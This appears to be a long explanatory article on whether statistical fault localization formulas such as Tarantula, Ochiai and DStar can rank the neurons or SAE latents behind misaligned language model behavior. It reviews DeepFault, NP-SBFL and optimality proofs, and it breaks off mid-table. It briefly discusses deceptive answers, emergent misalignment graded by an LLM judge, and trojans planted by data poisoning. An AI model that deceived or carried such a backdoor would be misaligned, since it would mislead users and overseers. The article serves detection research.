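# Can statistical fault localization find the components behind misaligned model behavior?

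## What is statistical fault localization, and what would it look for in a neural network?

Statistical fault localization, also called spectrum-based fault localization, is a family of methods for finding bugs in software. A developer runs a program on many inputs and records which parts of the code executed in each run and which runs failed. The developer then ranks the parts by how strongly their execution is associated with failure, and starts debugging from the top of the list. These methods take little extra effort because they use data that testing already produces.

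The calculation needs only a set of runs, a verdict on each, and a record of which parts were active, so the parts don't have to be code. We can collect all of this for a language model and rank its neurons by how strongly their activity correlates with deceptive answers. It is harder to tell whether the top-ranked neurons produce the deception. That depends on distinctions that people who debug ordinary programs have mostly been able to ignore.

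### Ranking code by its association with failure

In software engineering, a fault is an incorrect step in the code, an error is the incorrect program state that arises when the fault executes, and a failure is the wrong output that someone observes. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (de Souza, Chaim and Kon, 2016) takes these definitions from an IEEE standard. Debugging means tracing a failure back to its fault, and most developers still do it by hand with print statements and breakpoints. The survey credits Collofello and Cousins with the first technique that used the paths taken by tests to locate faulty code. Tarantula, which became the standard early method, followed in the early 2000s and colored each statement by its suspiciousness score.

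The raw data form a grid with one row per run and one column per component, where a component is whatever unit the developer wants to rank: a statement, a block, a function. Each cell holds a 1 if the component executed in that run and a 0 if it did not, and one extra column marks the runs that failed. Landsberg and Barr (2018), in *Doric*, define a component's spectrum as the four counts that summarize its column:

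- ef, the failing runs in which it was active
- ep, the passing runs in which it was active
- nf, the failing runs in which it was inactive
- np, the passing runs in which it was inactive

F is the total number of failing runs (ef + nf), and P is the total number of passing runs (ep + np). A suspiciousness score is computed from the spectrum, and a higher score means a stronger association with failure. The counts leave out information such as the order of execution, how often a component ran within one run, and which other components were active alongside it. Any formula that uses only these counts gives equal scores to two components with equal counts.

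Researchers have proposed well over a hundred formulas. Three come up constantly:

- Tarantula = (ef / F) / (ef / F + ep / P)
- Ochiai = ef / √(F × (ef + ep))
- DStar = ef² / (ep + nf)

Tarantula compares how often a component is active in failing runs with how often it is active in passing runs. A component that is equally common in both scores 0.5, and one that is active only in failing runs scores 1. Ochiai, which came to debugging from molecular biology, multiplies the share of all failures in which the component was active by the share of its active runs that failed, then takes the square root. A component scores high only when both shares are high. *The DStar Method for Effective Software Fault Localization* (Wong, Debroy and colleagues, 2014) introduced DStar, which has an adjustable exponent, usually set to 2.

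The formulas can disagree sharply about rare components. In a test with 100 failing and 100 passing runs, component A might be active in one failing run and no passing runs, while component B is active in 90 failing runs and 10 passing ones. Tarantula ranks A higher, with a score of 1.000 against 0.900 for B. Ochiai and DStar both rank B higher. Ochiai gives A 0.100 and B 0.900, and DStar gives A about 0.01 and B 405. A small program has few components like A, but a neural network with tens of thousands of rarely active units may have many. Proofs show that certain formulas are optimal for programs with a single fault, under assumptions that a network may not meet.

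### A fee calculator with one bug

*VoxelSBFL* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) illustrates Tarantula with a short program that calculates a fee. The program adds 5 for a priority order, then adds either a flat 10 or, if the fee depends on the amount, a percentage of that amount. For amounts above 200, it multiplies by 0.20 instead of the intended 0.10. Tests 1 and 2 fail, and tests 3, 4 and 5 pass. The table shows the paper's Tarantula scores and adds scores from the other two formulas, computed from the same counts.

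| Block | Code | Active in tests | ef | ep | nf | np | Tarantula | Ochiai | DStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b1 | if priority | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.632 | 1.29 |
| b2 | fee += 5 | 1, 3, 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.429 | 0.408 | 0.32 |
| b3 | if amount_based | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.632 | 1.29 |
| b4 | if amount > 200 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.750 | 0.816 | 3.64 |
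| b5 (faulty) | fee += 0.20 * amount | 1, 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 40.00 |
| b6 | fee += 0.10 * amount | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| b7 | fee += 10 | 4, 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| b8 | return fee | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.632 | 1.29 |

The faulty block b5 ran in both failing tests and in no passing test, so Tarantula gives it (2/2) / (2/2 + 0/3) = 1.000 and Ochiai gives it 2 / √(2 × 2) = 1.000. For b4, the condition that guards b5, Tarantula gives 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.750 and Ochiai gives 2 / √(2 × 3) = 0.816. DStar's denominator for b5 is zero, so the scores in the last column are calculated with 0.1 added to every denominator, as in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization in Python Programs* (Rezaalipour and Furia, 2023).

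All three formulas rank the fault first, but that result depends on a single test. Every route to b5 passes through b4, and only test 3 runs b4 without also running b5. Without test 3, both blocks would have two failing runs and no passing ones, so no formula could rank one above the other.

Such ties are common. Smytzek and Zeller (2026), in *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?*, describe a function that should return the median of three numbers, in which a correct line ties with the faulty one. The failing runs are the ones that reach the faulty line while x is greater than y, but a count of executed lines doesn't record that combination.

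Even so, the method does well by the standards of its field. Rezaalipour and Furia compared seven techniques on 135 real faults from 13 Python projects, and the spectrum-based ones located faults best. The others included mutation-based techniques, which make small changes to the code and observe which test results change. Spectrum-based ranking is also common in tools that write bug fixes automatically, according to *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026).

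### What there is to rank inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer computes updates and adds them to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step, leaving out a normalization operation, as

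h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′_ℓ),

where h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ and h′_ℓ is the vector once the attention update is in. Because every step is an addition, the final vector is the sum of the input and everything the layers contributed. That is what makes it sensible to talk about the contribution of one component at all.

The attention update is a sum over several attention heads. For each position, a head computes weights over positions in the text and adds a weighted mixture of information from them, so heads move information between positions. The feed-forward block, or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer one, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original size. Each entry of the longer vector is a neuron, and its value at a given token is its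 activation. The term "activation" also refers to other internal values a model computes during a run. A neuron with activation 3 adds three times its fixed direction to the residual stream.

Layers, heads and neurons are therefore obvious candidates for ranking. The individual coordinates of the residual stream are poorer candidates because, as Barez and colleagues explain, no operation singles out those axes, and rotating them all together would leave the computation the same. Neurons do have meaningful axes, since the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap.

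Researchers built sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to deal with this. An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns to approximate a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection: h ≈ Σ αᵢφᵢ, where φᵢ is a direction and αᵢ is its strength on the present token. Each direction, together with its strength, is called an SAE latent. On any given token, nearly all the strengths are zero. Some SAEs, such as the Llama Scope collection described in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), enforce this by keeping only the largest few. Latents are usually easier to interpret than neurons, though Barez and colleagues caution that many of them may play no causal role in the model.

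A run of a program executes some statements and skips others, but a run of a transformer computes every neuron at every token. To fill in a spectrum, researchers therefore have to choose an activity threshold, the activation value above which a component counts as active. But for SAE latents, zero is a natural inactive value.

### What counts as a test, and who decides that it failed

For a language model, a run is one prompt and the model's answer to it. A run fails if a stated test or grader finds that the answer goes against what the developers intended. Landsberg and Barr define a test case as a repeatable execution with an oracle, which is a rule for deciding whether the execution passes or fails. Language models fit that definition loosely because they usually generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce an acceptable answer once and a harmful one the next time.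 The pass or fail label therefore has to apply to the run rather than the prompt.

The oracle changes more. In the fee program it is arithmetic, but for misaligned behavior it is often another language model. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studies models that misbehave broadly after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. It uses GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to rate each answer's alignment from 0 to 100. The final score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability GPT-4o assigns to each. If it assigns 60% to a rating of 30 and 40% to a rating of 40, the answer scores 34. A separate coherence rating filters out gibberish that might otherwise be mistaken for misalignment. Under the coherence prompt printed in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), an answer can be completely wrong, or nasty, and still score 100 for coherence.

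A spectrum requires a pass or fail label for each answer, so the researcher must convert such ratings with a cutoff. Moving the cutoff from 30 to 40 would turn the answer that scored 34 from a pass into a failure and change every component's counts. Earlier studies checked this kind of judge against human ratings, which is reassuring about the average answer but less so about systematic errors. If a judge tends to mark down blunt answers, a ranking built on its labels will move the components behind bluntness toward the top, and this bias would not be visible in the scores.

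The fault has no obvious counterpart in a neural network. In the program, it was the 0.20 that a developer typed in a particular place. A network's weights come from training, and its tendency to give harmful answers may come from one component, from hundreds, or from the way they combine. There is also no corrected version of the network to compare against.

Kanwal and colleagues developed their method for a case with some of the same features. They studied robots controlled by neural networks and ranked small cubes of the space around the robot, counting a cube as active if the tip of the robot's arm passed through it. In tests on 96,000 simulated runs, the cube scores separated failing from successful runs not used in the ranking with an ROC-AUC of 0.704 (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The best competing measure, based on how unstable the robot's motion was, reached 0.655. So the arithmetic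 carries over to components that aren't code, although these cubes can't be repaired the way code can.

### Predicting, causing, and being the place to repair

A high score invites at least three conclusions about a component:

- It predicts failure: knowing that it was active helps one guess that the run failed.
- It causes failure: changing it changes how often runs fail.
- It is the place to repair: a change there removes the failure and leaves the rest of the behavior sound.

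In the fee program, all of these hold for b5. Block b4 predicts failure less well, but if a developer forces its condition to be false in the two failing tests, execution goes to b6, which multiplies by 0.10, and the fee comes out right. This technique is called predicate switching, and by its standard b4's condition also causes the failure. Keeping the condition false in every run would make all five tests pass. Most developers would still correct the number in b5, since the other change leaves a branch that can never run.

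Conversely, correct code can receive Tarantula's highest suspiciousness score, 1.000. De Souza and colleagues give the example of code in a catch block, which runs only after an error has occurred. No passing run reaches this code, so its execution perfectly predicts failure, but deleting it would not prevent the original error.

Navaratnarajah, Dakhama and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Causality-Based Fault Localization*, arguing that spectrum-based ranking measures association while developers want to know the cause. Their logic is right, but the field managed for two decades without settling the point, partly because a person reads the code at the end. A developer who finds a catch block at the top of the list immediately recognizes it as error handling and moves on.

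The other part is how researchers evaluate rankings. To check whether a ranking found the fault, they usually treat the lines changed by the programmer's patch as the fault, which makes cause and repair the same place by definition. *Evaluating the Impact of Experimental Assumptions in Automated Fault Localization* found this practice in 76% of the experiments where the question arose. In 136 of the 266 bugs it examined, or 51%, the root cause and the fix did not overlap at all. In one, a program allocates a text buffer that is too small on line 3, and the patch lowers a limit on line 6 to prevent the overflow. Scoring 19 localization techniques against root causes instead of fixes lowered their average effectiveness modestly, from 0.706 to 0.646 on a scale where 1 is best. In ordinary programs, cause and repair coincide about half the time, and when they don't, a ranking that leads to one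 is still of some use in finding the other.

A neuron in a neural network can't be read the way a line of code can, and there is no patch to show which component was at fault, so each conclusion needs its own evidence. An observational ranking, computed only from recorded activations and outcomes, gives direct evidence about prediction. Evidence about causes requires an intervention, a deliberate change to an internal activation or weight to see how the output changes. Ablation replaces a component's activation with zero or an average value, activation patching replaces it with the component's value from another run, and steering adds a chosen direction to the model's activations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes tools like these as testing whether an internal variable matters for a behavior on a specified distribution of inputs, so a result may not hold for other prompts.

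A successful intervention also doesn't establish where to repair the model. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers can locate a mechanism, confirm its causal role, and still fail to control the behavior reliably, in part because other components may compensate for the change. Interventions also take more computation than statistical scoring. Ablating 10,000 neurons one at a time requires rerunning the model for each one, whereas a single set of recorded runs is enough to give all 10,000 a suspiciousness score.

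## How are suspiciousness scores computed for neurons, and what did the first tests show?

In *DeepFault*, Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019) computed suspiciousness scores for the neurons of a neural network, which as far as they knew had not been done before. They used small image classifiers that sort pictures into ten categories. Ranking a language model's neurons involves much the same steps, and the assumptions behind each step are easier to see on a small network.

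### How DeepFault ranks neurons

In DeepFault, a run is one test image, and it passes if the network classifies the image correctly. For each run, the method records the activation of every neuron in the hidden layers, between input and output. It skips the input neurons, which only hold pixel values, and the output neurons, which mostly add up the previous layer's activations.

A neuron counts as active in a run if its activation is above a predefined threshold, whose value the paper doesn't give. Counts over all test images give the usual ef, ep, nf and np for each neuron, which Eniser and colleagues call its hit spectrum. They count separately for each category because images of the same category tend to activate the same neurons. With handwritten digits, for example, they compare the 4s that the network misclassified with the 4s that it classified correctly.

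DeepFault computes the scores with the Tarantula, Ochiai and DStar formulas, setting DStar's exponent to 3 instead of the usual 2. If two neurons tie, it ranks the one in the deeper layer higher, on the grounds that deeper neurons learn more meaningful features. This is a guess about where faults are, and it affects the ranking wherever ties are common. DeepFault then selects the top k neurons as a group, because a network's decision combines the effects of many neurons and Eniser and colleagues saw little value in looking for a single faulty neuron.

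Since nobody can check a neuron by reading it, DeepFault uses the selected neurons to build new images:

1. Take an image that the network classifies correctly.
2. For each of the k neurons, calculate the gradient of its activation with respect to every pixel, which measures how much the activation would rise if that pixel's value rose slightly.
3. Average these gradients over the k neurons, multiply by a step size, and cap the change to any pixel at 10% of its range.
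4. Add the result to the image and keep all pixel values within the valid range.

If the network misclassifies the new image, Eniser and colleagues treat that as evidence that the selected neurons are at fault.

### The results on digits and photographs

The first tests used three networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and three on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. The MNIST networks had 150 or 160 hidden neurons and were at least 95% accurate. The CIFAR-10 networks were larger and were 70% to 76% accurate.

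The study included a baseline of random neurons, spread over the layers in roughly the same way as the suspicious ones. Matching the spread matters because neurons close to the output have more influence on it. The table gives the share of altered images that the network still classified correctly. It had classified all the originals correctly, so a lower share means the alterations caused more errors.

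| Network | k | Tarantula | Ochiai | DStar | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 | 1 | 26% | 16% | 20% | 59% |
| MNIST 1 | 10 | 23% | 20% | 23% | 75% |
| MNIST 2 | 1 | 30% | 20% | 50% | 49% |
| MNIST 2 | 10 | 40% | 23% | 26% | 86% |
| MNIST 3 | 1 | 16% | 10% | 13% | 39% |
| MNIST 3 | 10 | 13% | 13% | 13% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 1 | 10 | 20% | 16% | 90% | 79% |

On MNIST, exciting neurons with high suspiciousness scores clearly causes more misclassifications than exciting random ones. The gap is widest for groups of ten neurons, partly because the gradients of ten random neurons tend to change the image in conflicting ways. But exciting a single random neuron still made the first network misclassify 41% of the images.

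The CIFAR-10 results are less consistent. DStar did no better than random selection, possibly because a high exponent gives high scores to neurons that are always active. Each category has 1,000 test images, and a network with 70% accuracy gets about 300 wrong. A neuron that is active in every run then scores 300³ / 700, or about 38,600. A neuron that is active in 240 of the failing runs and 350 of the passing ones scores 240³ / (350 + 60), or about 33,700, even though only the second neuron carries any information about failure. Tarantula and Ochiai would both rank the second neuron first.

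Ochiai also did poorly on the third CIFAR-10 network. With k = 10, the network still classified 88% of Ochiai's images correctly, compared with 91% for random neurons. With k = 50, the average loss, a measure of how far the network's output is from the right answer, was lower for Ochiai's images (0.04) than for the random ones (0.48), even though Ochiai's were supposed to be harder to classify.

### What a misclassified image says about a neuron

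Eniser and colleagues' experiment shows that small changes to an image can activate the selected neurons and make the network misclassify the image. They conclude that these neurons are insufficiently trained, but the experiment doesn't show that. Researchers can make such images, called adversarial examples, for most image classifiers without ranking any neurons.

A neuron that works correctly could produce the same result. Suppose a neuron detects the closed loop at the top of a 9. It will be active in many runs where the network mistakes a 4 for a 9 and inactive in most runs where the network reads the 4 correctly, so it will get a high suspiciousness score for the category 4. Changing a picture of a 4 to excite this neuron will make the network more likely to answer 9, even though the neuron responds correctly in all of these runs.

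The test also doesn't isolate the selected neurons, since changing the pixels changes activations throughout the network. When Eniser and colleagues built MNIST images to excite only Tarantula's top neuron, 78% of its top ten neurons became more active. They could have tried the opposite experiment, lowering the selected neurons' activations on the images the network originally got wrong and checking whether the errors went away. That would have connected the neurons to the failures that produced the ranking, rather than to new failures on altered images.

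### From single neurons to paths

Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023) raised a different objection to DeepFault in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*. They argued that it scores each neuron in isolation, although errors travel from layer to layer. Their method, NP-SBFL, ranks neurons within each layer and links the top ones into a path.

It begins by finding the neurons that mattered for each decision, using a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. The technique starts with the network's output score for a category and passes it backward, dividing it among the neurons of each layer according to how much they contributed:

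R_j = Σ_k (x_j w_jk / Σ_i x_i w_ik) R_k

Here x_j is the activation of neuron j, w_jk is the weight of its connection to neuron k in the next layer, and R_k is the relevance that neuron k has already received. The total relevance is the same in every layer. NP-SBFL then keeps the smallest set of neurons in each layer whose relevance adds up to more than 70% of the output score. Only these neurons, called the critical neurons for that image, are candidates for the path. A neuron counts as active if its activation is above zero.

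Hashemifar and colleagues used Tarantula, Ochiai and a third formula, Barinel, which is ef / (ef + ep). When F and P are the same for every neuron, Tarantula and Barinel both depend only on the ratio of ef to ep, so they must rank the neurons in the same order. The two formulas' results are identical in the study's rerun of DeepFault but differ in NP-SBFL, which suggests that F and P vary between neurons there. The printed algorithm would cause this, because it counts a correctly classified image as a failing run for every neuron that was not critical to it. This may be an error only in the printed version, but if the program does the same, its scores partly measure how often a neuron was not critical.

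NP-SBFL tests a path by building images as DeepFault does, except that it raises the selected neurons' activations one layer at a time while keeping the selected neurons in earlier layers active. With Tarantula and k = 50, the third CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 31% of NP-SBFL's images and 86% of DeepFault's. DeepFault's images lowered accuracy more in a few cases. For example, with k = 1, the first MNIST network correctly classified 48% of NP-SBFL's images and 38% of DeepFault's.

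Much of NP-SBFL's advantage seems to come from building images in stages. Hashemifar and colleagues also tried the same ranking with ordinary, single-stage image building. With Tarantula and k = 10, the first MNIST network classified 82% of the single-stage images correctly, compared with 34% of the staged ones. The staged images were also about 1.4 to 2.2 times as far from the originals as DeepFault's on MNIST. The study had no random-neuron baseline to show how much damage the staged procedure does by itself.

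The study's main result is a "fault detection rate" of 96.75% for NP-SBFL with Tarantula, against 89.90% for DeepFault with Ochiai. These figures measure how often the misclassified images activated the selected neurons, averaged over models and values of k, rather than the share of faulty neurons that each method found. The procedure had built those images to activate those neurons. For the third CIFAR-10 network, DeepFault with Ochiai has a detection rate of 100%, although the network classified more than 99% of its images correctly.

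In the convolutional networks used for CIFAR-10, the two methods also selected largely different neurons. Hashemifar and colleagues take this as a sign that their method finds neurons with more effect on errors. But there was no known fault to check against, so it is equally possible that DeepFault selected the right neurons, or that neither method did.

### Studies with known faults

Neither DeepFault nor NP-SBFL was tested on a network with a known faulty neuron. Other research on deep learning bugs has a different kind of ground truth. *DeepLocalize* (Wardat, 2021) collected 40 buggy models from Stack Overflow and GitHub, together with the patches that fixed them. Its tool detected a fault in 34 of the 40 and located it in 21. The best debugging approach in Keras, a widely used deep learning library, detected faults in 32 and located none. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques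 for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared fault localizers on a benchmark that also includes real reported faults.

In this line of work, the fault is usually a mistake in the program that builds or trains the network. Hashemifar and colleagues list a learning rate that is too high, badly chosen initial weights, and the wrong activation function as typical examples. A patch shows which setting was wrong, and a tool that identifies that setting has found the fault in the ordinary sense. But a bad learning rate affects every weight in the network, so the patch doesn't identify a neuron that a suspiciousness ranking should put first.

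Neural trojans come closer to a fault whose location is known. A trojan is a hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a network and that appears only under rare conditions. Because it is planted, the experimenter knows exactly what the failure is and what triggers it. But if the attacker plants it by poisoning the training data, nobody chooses which neurons will carry it.

A more direct test would be easy to run. An experimenter could damage the weights of one neuron in a working network, collect passing and failing runs, and see how high that neuron ranks. A high rank would show that the scores can find a fault confined to one neuron, but not whether the failures that training produces are ever confined to one neuron.

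### Deciding when a neuron is active

A network computes every neuron on every run, so the threshold alone determines which neurons count as active, and changing the threshold can change the ranking.

NP-SBFL's threshold of zero has some justification. Its networks use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero, so a neuron at zero passes nothing on to the next layer. DeepFault's networks use a variant that multiplies negative values by 0.01, so their neurons are almost never exactly at zero. Many language models also use smooth functions with no clear off state. Hashemifar and colleagues criticize DeepFault for needing an arbitrary threshold, and the criticism applies to most networks one would want to study.

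Here is an invented example with two neurons, four failing runs and four passing runs.

| Neuron | Activations in failing runs | Activations in passing runs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.7, 0.9, 1.4 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 |
| B | 1.6, 2.0, 1.3, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.2, 0.9 |

The scores depend on whether the threshold is 0.5 or 1.0:

| Threshold | Neuron | ef | ep | nf | np | Tarantula | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
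| 0.5 | A | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.800 | 0.894 |
| 0.5 | B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.612 |
| 1.0 | A | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 1.0 | B | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1.000 | 0.866 |

With a threshold of 0.5, both formulas rank A first. With a threshold of 1.0, Ochiai ranks B first and Tarantula gives both neurons the maximum score. DeepFault would break that tie by ranking the neuron in the deeper layer first. The network and its outputs are the same at both thresholds.

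A is actually the better predictor. Its activation is higher in every failing run than in any passing run, so a threshold of 0.65 would separate them perfectly, while no threshold does this for B. This suggests giving each neuron its own threshold, which also helps because some neurons have much larger activations than others. One could also drop thresholds and compare the activations directly, for instance by pairing each failing run with each passing run and counting how often the failing run has the higher activation. It does in 16 out of 16 pairs for A and 13 out of 16 for B.

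When researchers tune thresholds to the labels, some neurons will separate the runs well by luck, because there are tens of thousands of neurons and only a few hundred runs. They can guard against this by choosing the thresholds on one set of runs and calculating the scores on another.

### Combining activity over many tokens

An image classifier processes each picture once, but a neuron in a language model has a separate activation at every token. A spectrum holds only one entry per neuron for each run, so computing it requires a rule for combining hundreds of activations into one.

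The closest match to ordinary fault localization is to count a neuron as active in an answer if it exceeds the threshold on at least one token, just as a statement counts as executed if it runs at least once. Under this rule, a neuron is more likely to count as active in a longer answer. For example, a neuron that is active on a random 1% of tokens and has nothing to do with the failure has a 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, chance of counting as active in a 200-token answer, but only about a 39% chance in a 50-token answer. If the failing answers are long explanations of something harmful and the passing answers are short refusals, Tarantula gives this neuron a suspiciousness score of 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.39), or about 0.69. Thousands of irrelevant neurons would get a similar score.

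Averaging over the tokens removes most of this effect but can hide brief events. A neuron that reaches 10 on one decisive token and stays at zero on the other 199 has an average of 0.05. Using only the last token of the prompt makes all runs comparable but misses anything that happens after the model starts to write. Including the answer also picks up neurons that respond to harmful text the model has already written, much like the catch block that runs only after an error. Each option is reasonable, but they can produce different rankings.

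The test that DeepFault and NP-SBFL relied on doesn't work on text either. It builds inputs by gradient, which, as Hashemifar and colleagues point out, requires a continuous input space. A pixel's brightness can be changed slightly, but words have no intermediate values between them.

### Predicting robot failures from regions of space

Kanwal and colleagues' robot-arm study shows how much such choices matter when data is plentiful. They compared 34 formulas on simulated runs in which four different models tried to pick up objects. They predicted each new run's outcome from the highest percentile rank among the cubes of space the arm had passed through. The best ROC-AUC, averaged over models and test conditions, was 0.704, achieved by both the Harmonic Mean and Rogot2 formulas. That beat every measure based on unstable motion, but a measure that used the positions of the object and the goal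 scored 0.756.

Rogot2 is the average of four shares: the share of failed runs in which a component was active (ef/F), the share of passed runs in which it was inactive (np/P), the share of its active runs that failed, and the share of its inactive runs that passed. Harmonic Mean equals four times Rogot2, minus 2, so both formulas rank components in the same order. Tarantula scored 0.655. Ochiai, the best formula in several of DeepFault's MNIST tests, scored 0.471, slightly worse than guessing.

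A likely reason is that Ochiai gives high scores to cubes that nearly every run visits, such as those around the arm's starting position. About 63% of the runs failed, so a cube that every run visits scores √0.63, or 0.79. A cube visited in 10% of the failing runs and no passing runs scores only √0.1, or 0.32. Visits to a cube that every run passes through can't help predict which runs will fail, even if that cube ranks highest. Neurons that are almost always active would cause the same problem in a network that fails often, and more neurons count as almost always active when the activity threshold is low.

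Cube size affected the ranking of the formulas much as a threshold affects the ranking of neurons. For one model, EO1, Tarantula rose from 0.546 with the smallest cubes to 0.709 with the largest, while the Zoltar formula fell from 0.671 to 0.500. Kanwal and colleagues also had to combine many moments into one entry per run, and they counted each cube once per run, however long the arm stayed in it. Their recordings average exactly 80 positions per run, so they largely avoided the problem of answers varying in length.

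The predictions needed a fair amount of data and did not transfer well to another task. Harmonic Mean's ROC-AUC was about 0.55 when the map of suspicious cubes was built from only ten runs, and 0.653 with 200. When Kanwal and colleagues applied maps from the picking-up task to a task in which the robot had to move one object near another, the best formula reached 0.589.

They describe their result as a way to tell failing runs from successful ones, and they don't claim to have located a cause. No cube in the data is labeled as the cause of a run's failure, and a cube of empty space isn't part of the model. The arm passes through it because of something the model computed earlier, but the cube's score still helps predict the failure.

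## Do the proofs that some formulas are optimal hold for networks?

If a program has exactly one fault, every failing run must have executed it. A component that was inactive in even one failing run therefore can't be the fault, even if its activity otherwise correlates closely with failure. The proofs that certain formulas are optimal rely on this fact, and the formulas give it priority over all other evidence. In a neural network, this priority can put harmless components at the top of the ranking because they are always active.

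### An optimal formula for a very small program

Naish, Lee and Ramamohanarao, in *A Model for Spectra-based Software Diagnosis*, proved their main result for a program with two if-then-else statements. The first runs either S1 or S2, which are both correct. The second runs either S3, which is correct, or S4, which is faulty but sometimes still gives the right result. S1 and S2 add noise, since in a small set of tests one of them may happen to run in most of the failures.

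Their paper introduces two formulas:

- O = −1 if nf > 0, and np otherwise
- Op = ef − ep / (P + 1)

O rejects every component that was inactive in at least one failing run and ranks the rest by how many passing runs they were inactive in. Op does nearly the same thing in one expression. Its fraction is always less than 1, so passing runs only affect the order of components with equal ef. When there is only one fault, O and Op always rank it in the same position.

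Landsberg and Barr call a formula single-fault optimal if it scores every component that was active in all failing runs above every component that wasn't. Op has this property, but Tarantula doesn't, because it can give the top score to a component that was active in only one of the failing runs.

The theorem compares formulas by their total score over every possible collection of t runs of the small program that includes at least one failure, counting each collection once. For each collection, a formula earns 1 point if it ranks S4 alone at the top, 1/k if S4 shares the top with k − 1 others, and nothing if another statement ranks above S4. O and Op are optimal in the sense that, for every t, no formula that uses only the four counts earns a higher total.

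Since S4 always has nf = 0, moving a statement with nf > 0 up the ranking can never help. Among statements with nf = 0, only ep varies, so it remains to show that preferring the statement with more passing runs never helps. Naish and colleagues count the collections in which S4 has one passing run fewer than S1, and those in which it has one more. With y + 1 runs that use only one of the two statements and y that use only the other, the collections favoring O's order outnumber the rest by y + 2 to y + 1 for every y.

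With 100 tests, Op scores 96.8% of the available points, Ochiai 91.3% and Tarantula 82.2%. These are averages, and another formula can score higher on some of the collections. For example, when S4 runs in more than 90% of the tests, ranking by ef alone scores 96.9% and Op 94.4%. Naish and colleagues argue that their proof extends to a much broader class of programs with one bug, but they report variants of the program in which O is not optimal because the faulty statement runs almost every time.

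### The same ranking from Bayes' theorem

Kang, Choi and Yoo (2022), in *A Bayesian Framework for Automated Debugging*, derive the same ranking in a few lines. They start by treating every component as equally likely to be the fault. They then assume that a run fails with the same probability p whenever the fault is active, and never fails otherwise.

Now suppose that a particular component is the fault, and ask how probable the observed outcomes are:

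- Each failing run in which it was active contributes a factor of p.
- Each passing run in which it was active contributes 1 − p.
- Each passing run in which it was inactive contributes 1.
- Each failing run in which it was inactive contributes 0.

By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the component is the fault is proportional to the product:

0^nf × 1^np × p^ef × (1 − p)^ep

One failing run in which the component was inactive makes the whole product zero. If nf is 0, the first factor is 1. The remaining components all have ef = F, so p^ef is the same for each and only (1 − p)^ep differs. Whatever the value of p, a component is more probable the fewer passing runs it was active in, which is also how O ranks the components.

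In the fee calculator, blocks b2, b6 and b7 each didn't run in at least one failing test, so their probability of being faulty is zero. If p is 0.5, the other blocks have weights of 1 for b5, 0.5 for b4, and 0.125 each for b1, b3 and b8. Dividing by the total gives the faulty block b5 a probability of 53%, b4 27%, and the others about 7% each. A different p would change the percentages but not the order.

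If p is close to zero, the weights become almost equal, and the ranking becomes the one produced by a formula called Binary, which only separates components with nf = 0 from the rest. Kang and colleagues point out that good results from Binary would therefore suggest that the fault often runs without causing a failure.

### Why no formula wins every time

Later theorists compared formulas case by case instead of averaging over collections of tests, using a framework that Kang and colleagues credit to Xie and colleagues. A formula is maximal if no other formula does at least as well in every case and better in some. O and Binary are both maximal. A greatest formula would do at least as well as every other in every case, but Yoo and colleagues proved that none exists. Their analysis assumes a single fault, deterministic code and at least one failing test.

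A small example shows why no formula can be the greatest. Suppose components X and Y are both active in every failing run, but X is also active in 10 passing runs and Y in 20. O ranks X first, which is right if X is the fault. But a fault can run without causing a failure, so a program in which Y is the fault could produce the same counts. For that program, a formula that ranked Y first would do better than O. The four counts for each component are the same in both programs, so any formula that ranks one component above the other will rank them wrongly in one program.

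According to Kang and colleagues, this result led researchers to stop designing new formulas and start combining existing ones with other kinds of information. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations* (Zou, Liang and colleagues, 2018) combined techniques that use several kinds of information. The combination put three times as many real faults at the top of its ranking as the best single technique did.

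### How Op did on real faults

Op did well on the benchmarks in use when Naish and colleagues introduced it. On 137 small programs with one bug each, it placed an average of 14.4% of the executed lines ahead of the bug, compared with 18.5% for Ochiai and 22.5% for Tarantula. But most of the bugs in those benchmarks were planted.

Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating & improving fault localization techniques*, tested whether such results hold for mistakes programmers make in practice. They took 323 real faults from open-source Java projects and created 3,242 artificial ones by making small changes to the same statements. The table gives the average share of the program a developer would read before reaching a faulty statement, so lower is better.

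| Formula | Artificial faults | Real faults |
|---|---|---|
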